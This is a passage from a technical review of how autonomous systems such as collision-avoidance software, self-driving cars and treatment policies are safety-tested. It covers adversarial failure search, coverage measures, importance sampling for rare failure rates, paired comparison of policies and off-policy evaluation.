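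Some of the failures were useful to the developers. In one, a simulated pilot took five seconds to respond to an instruction to climb, and the two aircraft crossed in altitude during that time. The pilot's aircraft was then below the other and climbed towards it. In another, three aircraft all received instructions to fly at the same vertical rate, so they closed in on each other without separating. This happened because the aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The development team already knew of this problem and was working on it.

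Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the adversary for making one fail while the other stayed safe. They kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each of 2,700 encounters. Only ACAS X failed in 28 of these runs, and the reverse search found 39 in which only TCAS failed. Several runs can come from the same encounter, so it is fairer to compare the number of encounters, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. Both counts agree with larger random studies that found ACAS X safer.

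### Crashes that nobody could avoid

Other failures were less useful. In some, a pilot first flew aggressively in the opposite direction to the instruction. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards its neighbour just before they passed, too late for any system to help. These cases illustrate the main objection to adversarial testing, which is that an adversary that can do anything will nearly always cause a crash, for example by swerving an oncoming car into the tested car's lane at the last moment.

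The objection covers both implausible crashes, such as one caused by the pilot who dives at another aircraft, and unavoidable ones. In the crossing example, it is quite plausible that a child runs out 8 metres ahead of the car, but the car needs 12 metres to stop. Whether a crash counts as unavoidable also depends on when the scenario begins, because a more cautious policy might have approached the child more slowly.

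The likelihood term in the reward steers the search away from implausible crashes, provided that p(x) is accurate. In the ACAS X study it was not entirely accurate, because the simulator left out the early alerts that make real pilots aware of nearby traffic. Lee and colleagues therefore judged the sudden manoeuvres to be even rarer than their model predicted.

Testers can also penalise the adversary for breaking traffic rules, a method Corso and colleagues describe for simulated drivers. The penalty keeps the adversary off the wrong side of the road, but it also discourages speeding and running red lights, which real drivers do every day.

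Neither remedy ensures that the tested system could have avoided the crash. One way to check is to search first for a collision and then for something the tested car could have done to prevent it. Testing two systems side by side gives similar evidence when one crashes and the other doesn't. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the same seeds can produce different disturbances once the two systems have acted differently.

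Starting from real crashes is another way to keep scenarios plausible. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) used records of 143 two-car crashes in China and concentrated on rear-end collisions, the most common type. Reconstructions gave realistic ranges for both cars' speeds, the gap between them and the front car's braking. Varying these four quantities in small steps within those ranges produced 60,480 possible scenarios. Baidu's driving software, Apollo, controlled the rear car.

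Zhou's search used simulated annealing. It changed a scenario slightly, simulated it and recorded the shortest time to collision. If that time fell, the search kept the new scenario. If it rose by Δ, the search kept the new scenario with probability exp(−Δ/T). T starts high and falls, so at first the search can easily leave a cluster of similar crashes and look elsewhere. About 23% of the scenarios it tested ended in a crash, compared with 4% for random testing.

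Values that are each within a realistic range can still form an unrealistic combination. In the harshest combination, the tested car travels at 16.5 m/s, 13.5 m behind a car that is travelling at 5.5 m/s and braking at 1.85 m/s². To avoid a collision, the tested car must immediately brake at 6.3 m/s². If it reacts half a second late, it must brake at 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can manage. Some of the crashes the search found may therefore have been impossible to avoid by braking alone.

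### Altering recorded traffic

Newer methods use models trained on real traffic to keep the adversary's driving realistic. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, start from a recorded scene in which nothing went wrong and look for the road user whose behaviour kept it safe, such as a driver who waited at a junction. Where two paths cross, they score each candidate by

v_rel / (Δt + 0.5)

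where v_rel is the relative speed and Δt is the difference in arrival times at the crossing point, in seconds. At a relative speed of 12 metres per second, a car due one second after the tested car scores 8, while one due four seconds after it scores 2.7.

CounterScene then changes only the vehicle with the highest score. It uses a diffusion model, which generates traffic by removing noise from random paths in stages. As the noise is removed, CounterScene pulls the chosen vehicle towards the crossing point and reduces the difference in arrival times. Other road users react as the model learned from real traffic.

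Jing and colleagues tested this on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and compared it with five other generators. The table shows CCDiff, the competitor that stayed closest to the recordings, and the three generators with the highest collision rates. All figures are averages over simulations of 8 to 10 seconds.

| Generator | Scenes ending in a collision | Average distance from the recorded paths |
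|---|---|---|
| CounterScene | 22.7% | 1.88 m |
| STRIVE | 15.3% | 2.72 m |
| VAE | 13.3% | 3.09 m |
| CCDiff | 12.3% | 2.09 m |

On scenes from nuPlan, which none of the models had trained on, CounterScene and CCDiff tied at 40.2% after seven seconds, but CounterScene again stayed closer to the recordings. The choice of vehicle affected realism more than danger. With everything else fixed, switching from a random choice to CounterScene's raised the share of scenes with collisions from 10% to 11%, but reduced the average distance from the recording from 1.02 metres to 0.72.

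Jing and colleagues argue that a crash caused by an implausible path has little value as a test, because a competent driving system would not meet it in practice. But their measure of plausibility is fairly rough. A path can stay within two metres of the recording and still contain something hardly any driver would do, such as pulling out in front of a car in plain view. The collision rates come from the most dangerous of 16 attempts at each scene, so they don't estimate how often a driver who failed to wait would cause a crash.

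Altering an existing vehicle works only if there is a suitable one nearby. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes COSTER, a method that adds a new vehicle and works backwards from the collision. A model trained on Waymo's public recordings first predicts the likely positions and motion of vehicles around the tested car. COSTER picks the moment when the predicted speeds vary most, because earlier research linked such variation to crashes. It places the new vehicle in a likely position touching the tested car, and a second model generates a path the vehicle could have taken to get there.

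An earlier method, Adv-BMT, also works backwards but places the vehicle at random. Its vehicles crossed the edge of the road in 62.3% of cases, compared with 10.2% for COSTER. When Kim and Choi combined random placement with COSTER's path generator, the figure was still 51.8%, so most of the improvement came from choosing a plausible collision. COSTER produced a usable scenario from 74.1% of recordings, while two methods that alter existing vehicles did so from less than 9%.

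The collision is certain only if the tested car follows its recorded path. A candidate policy in closed loop can brake or swerve, so COSTER's scenarios are more useful as tests than guaranteed crashes would be. Developers can also train agents on them. Driving agents trained this way collided in 22% of difficult recorded scenes, compared with 32% for agents trained on unaltered recordings. However, a developer who does this needs different scenarios for the release test. COSTER covers only collisions between vehicles, so it can't produce the pedestrian at the crossing.

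### When the search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the ACAS X search found no near mid-air collision. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. The rule of three does not apply here because it requires independent runs drawn from p(x), and the adversary's runs depend on earlier ones and are deliberately biased towards danger.

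Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning also tend to exploit the failures they already know and neglect the rest, as Beard and Baheri (2022) observe in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*. Their method lowers the reward along a route to failure once the adversary has learned it well, but they demonstrated it only on a grid of 16 squares. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, look for failures that are both likely and varied. They use a stand-in that is easier to test to decide which tests to run on the real system. In driving and robotics tasks, this found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

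*DreamTest* (2026) identifies two ways a search can appear more successful than it is. Failures recorded during training may no longer occur with the final agent, and a search that starts from known failures may find the same ones again. Rerunning every case with the final agent and counting only new failures corrects for both problems.

To interpret an empty search, a tester needs to know how much of the space of disturbances it explored, which is called coverage. One measure is dispersion, the distance from the most isolated untested point to its nearest test:

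max over x of min over i of d(x, xᵢ)

If a tester tries detection delays of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 second, and the policy passes every time, any range of failing delays between them must be narrower than 0.1 seconds. This is useful if failures come in broad ranges, as they do when a longer delay is always worse, but a neural network could also fail at isolated delays between the tested ones.

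Another measure, star discrepancy, compares the share of tests in each region with the region's share of the space. If 90 of 100 tests use delays in the upper half of the range, that half has 90% of the tests but 50% of the space, a discrepancy of 0.4. A search that concentrates on danger will score badly on this measure, so it makes sense to spread some of the tests evenly. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends evenly spread tests as a fallback when the hardest tasks reveal no failures and the tester does not know where else to look.

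Testing evenly spaced values soon becomes impossible as the number of disturbances grows. Eleven delays are enough for one disturbance, but choosing one of 11 values at each of 50 time steps gives 11⁵⁰ sequences. Testers can instead measure coverage of the states that the simulation reaches, such as positions and speeds. Many conceivable states are unreachable, however, so the tests may never reach full coverage. Corso and colleagues describe a rule under which the tester stops when new tests add little coverage. The gains may be small only because the search is stuck, though.

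Zhou reports that the search covered 96.8% of crash scenarios, compared with 25.1% for random testing. The paper defines the denominator as every crash scenario that at least one of the four tested methods found, so crashes that all four missed do not count. The published numbers do not fit that definition, so the denominator actually used is unclear. For harmless scenarios, the four coverage figures add up to only 56%, when they would have to total at least 100%. Because all the methods share the same denominator, the search still found almost four times as many crash scenarios as random testing, but the 96.8% doesn't show that few crashes remain.

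Mathematical checking can direct a search towards situations that earlier data missed. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) grouped the recorded states of a trained policy into a small graph and used a program called a model checker to look for unsafe routes through it. They then searched for failures by running the policy from the states with the highest estimated risk and by altering familiar states to reach less familiar ones. They tested the method on two simulated navigation problems and on insulin dosing for a simulated patient with diabetes.

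The model checker found between 5 and 11 violations per task, while the search found 94 and 86 in the two navigation tasks. Le and colleagues then added a safety shield, a second policy that takes over when the estimated risk is high. With the shield, the model checker found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still found 63 and 57, which a developer using only the checker would have missed.

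For insulin dosing, the rival method DRLFuzz found the most violations, 100, but they were much closer to the recorded data than those from Le and colleagues' search. In both counts, a violation means that a learned estimate of future harm passed a threshold, not that harm was observed. Some of the altered states may also never arise in practice.

Le and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that their method misses a violation. The proof assumes that every unsafe trajectory either appears in the graph or begins in a state already marked as high-risk, which is close to assuming that the method has already identified where violations occur.

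## Estimating how often rare failures would occur

A search can show that an agent fails, but a release decision also depends on how often it would fail. Corso and colleagues define the failure probability as

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

The indicator 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} equals 1 if the disturbances x lead to a failure and 0 if they don't. E is the average over disturbances drawn from p(x).

### Why plain simulation is too slow

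The direct method is to draw n sets of disturbances from p(x), run the policy on each, and divide the number of failures by n. The result varies from batch to batch, with a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/n), where P is short for P_fail. Dividing by P gives the relative error, which for small P is

relative error ≈ 1/√(nP)

Estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% requires observing about 100 failures. If the policy fails once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs. At one second per run, a single computer would need more than three years.

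### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws disturbances from another distribution, the proposal q(x), which makes failures common, and then corrects for the change. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by q(x):

P_fail = ∫ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} p(x) dx = ∫ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The last expression is an average over draws from q(x), so the tester can estimate it from n runs:

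P̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) 1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ}, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

A failure that is a thousand times as common in the test as in reality counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as every failure that could happen in reality has some chance of occurring in the test.

Suppose x is the error in a car's measurement of the distance to the vehicle ahead, in standard deviations, and follows a standard normal distribution. The car brakes too late if x exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million. The tester instead draws x from a normal distribution with the same spread, centred on 4.75. The weight is then

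w(x) = exp(4.75²/2 − 4.75x)

About half the runs now fail. A failure at x = 4.75 has a weight of 0.0000126, and one at 5.75 has a weight of 0.00000011. The relative error after n runs is about √(5.4/n), so reducing it to 10% takes roughly 540 runs instead of 100 million.

The ideal proposal distribution would produce only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal P_fail, and a single run would give its exact value. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing P_fail, so practical methods approximate it.

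### A confident answer that is far too low

Now suppose that large negative errors are also dangerous. At x = −4 or below, the car measures the vehicle ahead as much closer than it is, brakes hard and is hit from behind. This has a probability of about 32 in a million, which brings the true failure rate to 33 in a million.

The proposal centred on 4.75 produces such an error about once in 10¹⁸ runs. After 540 runs, the tester would still report a failure rate of one in a million with an error bar of 10%, although the true rate is 32 times higher. The error bar does not include this discrepancy because it is calculated only from the failures that occurred in those runs. The method is still correct on average, but only because the one run in 10¹⁸ with such an error would have a weight of more than 10¹³.

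A common precaution is to draw some of the disturbances from p(x) itself. If a share α comes from the specialised proposal and the rest from p(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this cap to derive an upper limit that holds with confidence 1 − β:

P_fail ≤ P̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)(1 − α))

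V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The usual intervals for counts of failures don't apply here, because each failure contributes a weight instead of 1.

This limit is valid but takes many runs to tighten. With 540 runs, α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 3.2%. Reducing that term to one in a million takes about 17 million runs, more than the 3 million failure-free runs that the rule of three requires. The limit is more useful for more common failures. On a simulated quadrotor with a failure rate of about 1.37%, Dietrich and colleagues obtained an upper limit of 1.38% from a million runs, compared with 1.43% from plain simulation.

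### Three ways to find the failures

The cross-entropy method picks the proposal from a family with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with any centre. Corso and colleagues describe a version that approaches the failures in stages:

1. Draw disturbances from the current proposal, which at first is close to p(x), and run the policy on each.
2. Rank the runs by robustness and keep the most dangerous, often between 1% and 20% of them.
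3. Fit the next proposal to these runs, counting each in proportion to its weight p(x)/q(x).
4. Repeat until the cut-off in step 2 reaches actual failures, then use the final proposal for importance sampling.

In the example with one dangerous region, if the tester keeps the top 10% of runs, the cut-off rises from about 1.3 to 3.0 to 4.6, and reaches 4.75 in the fourth round. At 1,000 runs per round, that takes about 4,000 runs. But a single normal distribution with a fixed spread can't also cover the second region at −4. A mixture of several normal distributions could cover both, if the tester guessed how many to include.

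Multilevel splitting needs no such family. It treats a rare event as a chain of more common ones:

P_fail = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K

Here P_k is the probability that a run passes danger level k, given that it passed level k − 1. The tester draws N runs from p(x), keeps the most dangerous tenth, and sets the first level at the cut-off. The tester then copies these runs until there are N again, and changes each copy's disturbances in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the run back below the level. The tester chooses the steps so that runs beyond the level keep their relative probabilities under p(x). Six levels are enough for an event with a probability of one in a million, because 0.1⁶ = 0.000001.

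Each random step requires another simulation. With 5,400 copies and ten steps per level, reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 275,000 runs, provided that ten steps are enough to make the copies independent. If they aren't, the copies remain near-duplicates of a few early survivors. A type of failure that looks harmless at the first levels may also disappear from the copies before the last level.

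Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard levels with gradual ones. Let m(x) be the robustness of a run, with every failure counted as 0. The intermediate distributions are proportional to

p_k(x) = p(x) exp(−β_k m(x))

When β is 0, this is p(x). As β grows, safe runs become rarer. Each round has five steps:

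1. Raise β as far as possible while the new distribution still overlaps the old one.
2. Resample the current runs, favouring those that are more likely under the new distribution.
3. Move each sample in several steps, using the slope of m(x) to steer towards danger.
4. Train a neural network to reshape the samples into a standard bell curve, which makes successive distributions more alike.
5. Estimate how much the total probability Z shrank between the two distributions, using samples from both:

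Z_k/Z_{k−1} = E_{k−1}[√(p_k/p_{k−1})] / E_k[√(p_{k−1}/p_k)]

The rounds stop when a large enough share of the samples fail. Multiplying all the ratios by that share gives P_fail. In theory, this method needs 2.25 times as much computation to estimate a failure rate of one in a billion as one in a million, while plain simulation needs 1,000 times as much.

Sinha and colleagues allowed each method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000, and repeated each estimate ten times. The table shows the typical relative error, which is the square root of their mean squared errors.

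| Task | Failures per million | Plain simulation | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a rocket in gusty wind | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing, AttentionAgentRacer | 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing, WorldModelRacer | 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did worse than plain simulation on the hill, where the failures occupy a very irregular region. The two racing agents had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but one failed more than twice as often as the other.

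### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

All three methods need a measure of how close each run came to failing. Uesato and colleagues worked with a plain yes or no, such as whether the simulated humanoid fell. The final humanoid fell too rarely to provide much to learn from, but earlier versions from the same training had fallen much more often. The researchers used those records to train a network that predicts the probability of failure, F(x), from the starting condition and the stage of training. They then used the proposal

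q(x) ∝ √F(x) p(x)

The square root spreads the tests more widely than F(x) would. This is the best choice when the same starting condition sometimes leads to a failure and sometimes doesn't. To sample from the proposal, the tester draws a starting condition from p(x) and accepts it with probability √F(x). The tester runs the agent only on accepted conditions, counting each failure as 1/√F(x) and every other test as zero. The tester then multiplies the average over these tests by the mean of √F(x) over many draws from p(x), which takes little compute because it requires no simulation. If F(x) is ten times too high everywhere, the estimate doesn't change.

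The researchers tested this method on the humanoid and on an agent that drove around simulated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. They counted how many runs the method and random testing each needed to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three in 95% of attempts. The method needed 750 runs for driving, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction. The speedup over random testing for finding a single fall was much larger, at 3,100 times, because estimating a rate requires sampling every important type of failure.

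The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways similar to its predecessors, which isn't guaranteed. When Uesato and colleagues replayed starting conditions that had caused falls in training, one of five humanoid agents fell in none of them but still fell in other conditions. If the network's predictions are too low for some type of failure, the estimate will often be too low as well. They suggest also running plain simulation and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the computation.

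### Training traffic to test a car

Traffic is harder, because other drivers make new choices several times a second. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of all these choices:

w(x) = Π p(u_t | s_t) / q(u_t | s_t)

Here s_t is the traffic situation at time t and u_t is what the surrounding vehicles do. If every ratio were 1.1, a run of 100 steps would have a weight of nearly 14,000, and a few such runs could dominate the estimate.

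*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) avoids this by keeping most of the ratios at exactly 1. The simulated traffic behaves like recorded human traffic except at critical moments, when a neural network sets the probability that one chosen vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Reinforcement learning trains the network to reduce the variance of the estimated crash rate.

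Ordinary training data contain few critical moments for the network to learn from. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uncritical moments and joins up the rest. In a simpler task, where the aim was just to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. Feng and colleagues collected the data with a fixed policy because they found that using the network's latest version led to crash rates that were too low.

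The table shows how many tests each method needed for a 90% confidence interval extending 30% either side of the estimate. The plain figures for the real car are calculations.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 400 metres of two-lane highway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 |
| 25 kilometres of three-lane highway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
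| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

The real car drove on a physical track, while the surrounding vehicles existed only in a simulator connected to the car's software. These counts don't include training the traffic, but the researchers reused the traffic, without retraining it, to test a second driving model.

The best evidence that the method works comes from the two-lane highway simulations. The car crashed in 0.32% of tests among the trained traffic, and after reweighting, the crash rate agreed with the 0.16 per million measured in 234 million ordinary simulations. The results for the real car had no comparable check, and 156 tests could easily miss an entire type of crash. The traffic model also covers only vehicles and road layouts, so the results don't include crashes caused by bad weather.

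### Newer systems and longer runs

Later work has tried to control the weights in long runs by adapting the proposal to the situation. For a simulator in which disturbance x leads from state s to state s′, the ideal rule is

q(x | s) = p(x | s) P_fail(s′) / P_fail(s)

If a disturbance doubles the probability of failure, testers should therefore sample it twice as often as it would normally occur. They don't know the failure probability at each state, so they have to approximate it. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) use successive batches of runs to learn a sampling distribution based on this approximation. On four simulated systems, their method gave more accurate estimates than plain simulation and earlier importance sampling methods.

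*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to language models. The researchers keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of words produces a particular event. They sample from a proposal, which is a copy of the model with its weights adjusted to make the event more likely. Each output counts in proportion to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

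The researchers tested two small models on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, in the setting where estimates were easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for these events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar models. A copy can also concentrate on a few easy ways of producing the event and miss the others, as the proposal in the braking example did.

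For commercial driving software, methods for finding failures are more advanced than methods for estimating how often they occur. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a truck's planning software in simulations where another vehicle cut in front. The truck never crashed in 2,000 ordinary runs with sensor noise. Adaptive stress testing caused a crash in 95% of 300 runs. A diffusion model trained to generate dangerous noise caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, but its noise was much more likely to occur than the noise from adaptive stress testing. Neither result is an estimate of the failure rate, because the researchers did not reweight the runs by how likely their noise was. By the rule of three, the 2,000 runs without a crash give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.15% on the failure rate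 under this noise model.

### Comparing the estimate with a threshold

Corso and colleagues describe a system as safe enough if its failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. Statistics can't determine that threshold. One common benchmark is the human crash rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.9 crashes per million miles.

An agent's failure rate and the human crash rate must be in the same units, such as crashes per mile, before they can be compared. If a car meets a certain kind of crossing once per mile and crashes at one in a million of them, those crashes alone amount to more than half of the human crash rate.

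The tester should also compare the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval, since the true rate may be higher than the estimate. Suppose the estimate is 1.0 per million with a relative standard error of 10%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is then

1.0 × (1 + 1.645 × 0.1) = 1.16 per million

This meets a threshold of 1.2 but not one of 1.1. If the estimate stayed the same, reducing the error to 6% would be enough to meet the threshold of 1.1. In the braking example, that reduction would take about 1,500 runs. As with test drives, the tester should choose the number of runs in advance.

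An interval can also show that a system's failure rate is too high. Sinha and colleagues set a limit of ten missed landings per million for their rocket, whose true rate was 23 per million. Plain simulation within their budget would produce only one or two misses, too few to tell whether the rocket met the limit. Neural bridge sampling showed with confidence that the rate was above it.

A tester can also check whether the failure rate is below a threshold without estimating the rate itself. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, require 99% confidence that a policy breaks its safety limits in at most 1% of scenarios. This takes 459 independent runs without a violation, by the same calculation as for the rule of three. If a violation occurs, their method adds that scenario to the training scenarios,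 improves the policy and restarts the check. Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee somewhat. If each of 20 unsafe policies had a 1% chance of passing, there would be an 18% chance that at least one passed.

Policies trained this way passed on two tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and flying a quadrotor. Four policies trained with standard reinforcement learning methods failed both, although their average rewards had levelled off at similar values. They broke the limits in 2.6% to 14% of cart scenarios and 5% to 48% of quadrotor scenarios.

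### Why the result depends on p(x)

Those percentages apply only to the starting conditions that Curcio and colleagues chose. When they widened the range, the violation rates of the same four methods rose to 7–20% for the cart and 15–54% for the quadrotor.

A mathematical proof of safety covers only the conditions it assumes. In Sinha and colleagues' hill-climbing task, the controller had been proven to succeed from every starting position in a given range, provided the car began at rest. When they added a very small random starting speed, the controller failed in 16 runs per million.

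Estimates of rare failure rates are especially sensitive to the assumed p(x) because they depend on its extremes. In the braking example, suppose the sensor's errors are 10% larger than the tester assumed. The car then fails at 4.75/1.1 = 4.32 standard deviations instead of 4.75, and the failure rate rises from 1.0 to 7.9 per million. Running more simulations with the original p(x) would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

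Testers can check this sensitivity by reusing the same runs and replacing each weight with p′(x)/q(x), where p′(x) is a different distribution. In the braking example, the original 540 runs would give the new failure rate with an error of about 9%. This works only if the proposal q(x) covers the failures that matter under p′(x).

Another approach is to choose a pessimistic p(x). Warner and colleagues based theirs on the largest position errors that a sensor specification allows, so a sensor that meets the specification should do no worse. But their model draws the noise separately at each moment. A real sensor might place a vehicle two metres too far away for several seconds, which could be more dangerous than larger errors that cancel out.

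## Comparing a candidate policy with the current one

When an agent is already in service, its developers need to know whether the candidate policy would do better than the current one. If they trust their simulator, they can run both policies in it. Otherwise, they have to rely on data recorded under the logging policy.

### Both policies in the same simulated scenarios

Suppose policy A is in service and policy B is the candidate. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, A fails 200 times and B fails 150 times. If the tester drew a separate set of scenarios for each policy, B may simply have had easier ones. The standard error of the difference is then

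√(200 × 0.98 + 150 × 0.985) = 18.5

so the difference of 50 failures is about 2.7 standard errors.

Now suppose both policies faced the same 10,000 scenarios and 140 of the failures were shared. Shared failures cancel out of the comparison. What remains is 60 scenarios in which only A failed and 10 in which only B failed, and the standard error falls to

√(60 + 10 − 50²/10,000) = 8.4

The same difference is now about 6 standard errors. To get this precision from separate sets, the tester would need about 49,000 scenarios per policy. The improvement comes from the last term in the formula for the variance of a difference:

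Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The more often the two policies fail in the same scenarios, the larger the covariance and the more pairing helps. If their failures were unrelated, both policies would fail in only about three of the same scenarios by chance, and pairing would make almost no difference.

Both policies should also face the same random events, such as sensor noise, so testers give the simulator the same random seed for each pair of runs. The seed fixes the order of the random numbers but not what each number is used for. If B brakes earlier and one more car comes into view, the simulator may draw an extra number for that car's position error. This shifts every later draw by one, and a pedestrian who waited for A may step out in front of B. Testers can prevent this by giving each source of randomness its own sequence, with a fixed number of draws per time step.

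The ten scenarios in which only B failed need a closer look. If they all involve cyclists at night, B has a new weakness, even though its total is better. Pairing can't correct an error in the simulator that favours one policy. If the simulated brakes are too strong and B brakes later than A, B will look safer than it is.

### Estimating performance from another policy's records

A hospital's records contain each patient's measurements, the treatments the doctors chose and whether the patient survived. They show outcomes only for treatments the doctors gave. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a candidate policy would have done by giving more weight to patients whose treatment the candidate would probably have chosen.

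The probability of a recorded trajectory under a policy π is

P(trajectory) = p(s₀) Π π(a_t | s_t) T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the patient's state at step t, a_t is the treatment, and T is the probability of the next state. The tester doesn't know T, but it is the same whoever chooses the treatment. Dividing the probability under the candidate, π_e, by the probability under the logging policy, π_b, therefore removes it:

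w = Π π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

This is importance sampling again, except that the weights now correct for the agent's choices instead of the environment's. With N records and outcomes R, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/N) Σ wᵢRᵢ

Suppose doctors decided once for each of 400 similar patients whether to give a drug. They gave it to 100, of whom 80 survived, and withheld it from 300, of whom 180 survived. The candidate policy would give the drug with probability 75% instead of 25%. Each treated patient therefore counts as 0.75/0.25 = 3 patients, and each untreated patient as 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 of a patient. The estimated survival rate under the candidate policy is (3 × 80 + 180/3)/400 = 75%, compared with the actual rate of 65%.

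This calculation makes three assumptions:

- The doctors sometimes gave every treatment that the candidate might choose in that state.
- The tester knows the probability of each choice. For doctors, the tester has to estimate it from the records.
- The recorded state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

The candidate must also supply probabilities, which a language model writing free-form advice does not directly do. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a policy that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of treatments so that testers can compute the weights.

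### The horizon problem and the estimators that reduce it

The weights become a problem when a trajectory contains many decisions. Suppose the logging policy picks each of two actions half the time, while the candidate always picks the same action in a given state. Each match doubles the weight, and a single mismatch makes it zero. Over 20 steps, about one trajectory in a million (2²⁰) matches throughout, and its weight is about a million.

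With 10,000 records, there is a 99% chance that none matches, in which case the estimated survival rate is zero. If one record matches and that patient survived, the estimate is about 10,500%. The method is correct on average over many such studies, but no single study would give a usable answer.

Per-decision importance sampling reduces the problem when rewards arrive along the way. A later decision can't affect an earlier reward, so each reward r_t needs only the weight of the decisions up to that point:

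V̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_t γᵗ w_{0:t} r_t

The discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the 20-step example, half the records would contribute to the estimate of the first reward. The assumptions are the same as before, and the method doesn't help if the only reward is for surviving to the end.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

V̂ = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

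The estimate can no longer fall outside the range of observed outcomes, but with one matching record it equals that patient's outcome. The method is therefore biased in small samples and approaches the right answer only as the number of matching records grows. Testers can check for small samples with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision.

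Doubly robust estimators add a model, Q̂(s, a), that predicts the outcome of each treatment. For a single decision, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/N) Σ [ V̂(sᵢ) + wᵢ(Rᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

where V̂(s) is the model's average prediction for the treatments the candidate would choose. Suppose the model predicts 70% survival with the drug and 50% without, both ten points too low. Its prediction for the candidate is 65%, and the weighted errors add the missing ten points. For longer trajectories, the tester applies the same correction at every step, working backwards from the end. The estimate is correct on average if either the weights or the model is correct. But if almost no record has a useful weight, there is little to correct the model with.

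Fitted Q evaluation avoids multiplying weights altogether. It trains a model to predict the total future reward from each state and treatment, assuming that the candidate makes all later decisions. Training repeatedly moves the predictions towards

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Σ π_e(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next recorded state and a′ is a possible next treatment. This assumes that the state contains what is needed to predict the future, that the model can represent the true values, and that the records cover the treatments the candidate would use. Where they don't, the model extrapolates. Testers can also combine the methods. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, used fitted Q evaluation within a doubly robust estimate.

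### The AI Clinician

In sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels, but they do not agree on the best doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning to look for better doses.

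The researchers took the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston, divided them into four-hour steps, and grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states. At each step, the policy chose one of five fluid doses and one of five vasopressor doses. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. The researchers trained 500 versions of the policy and kept the one whose weighted importance sampling estimate had the highest 95% lower confidence limit.

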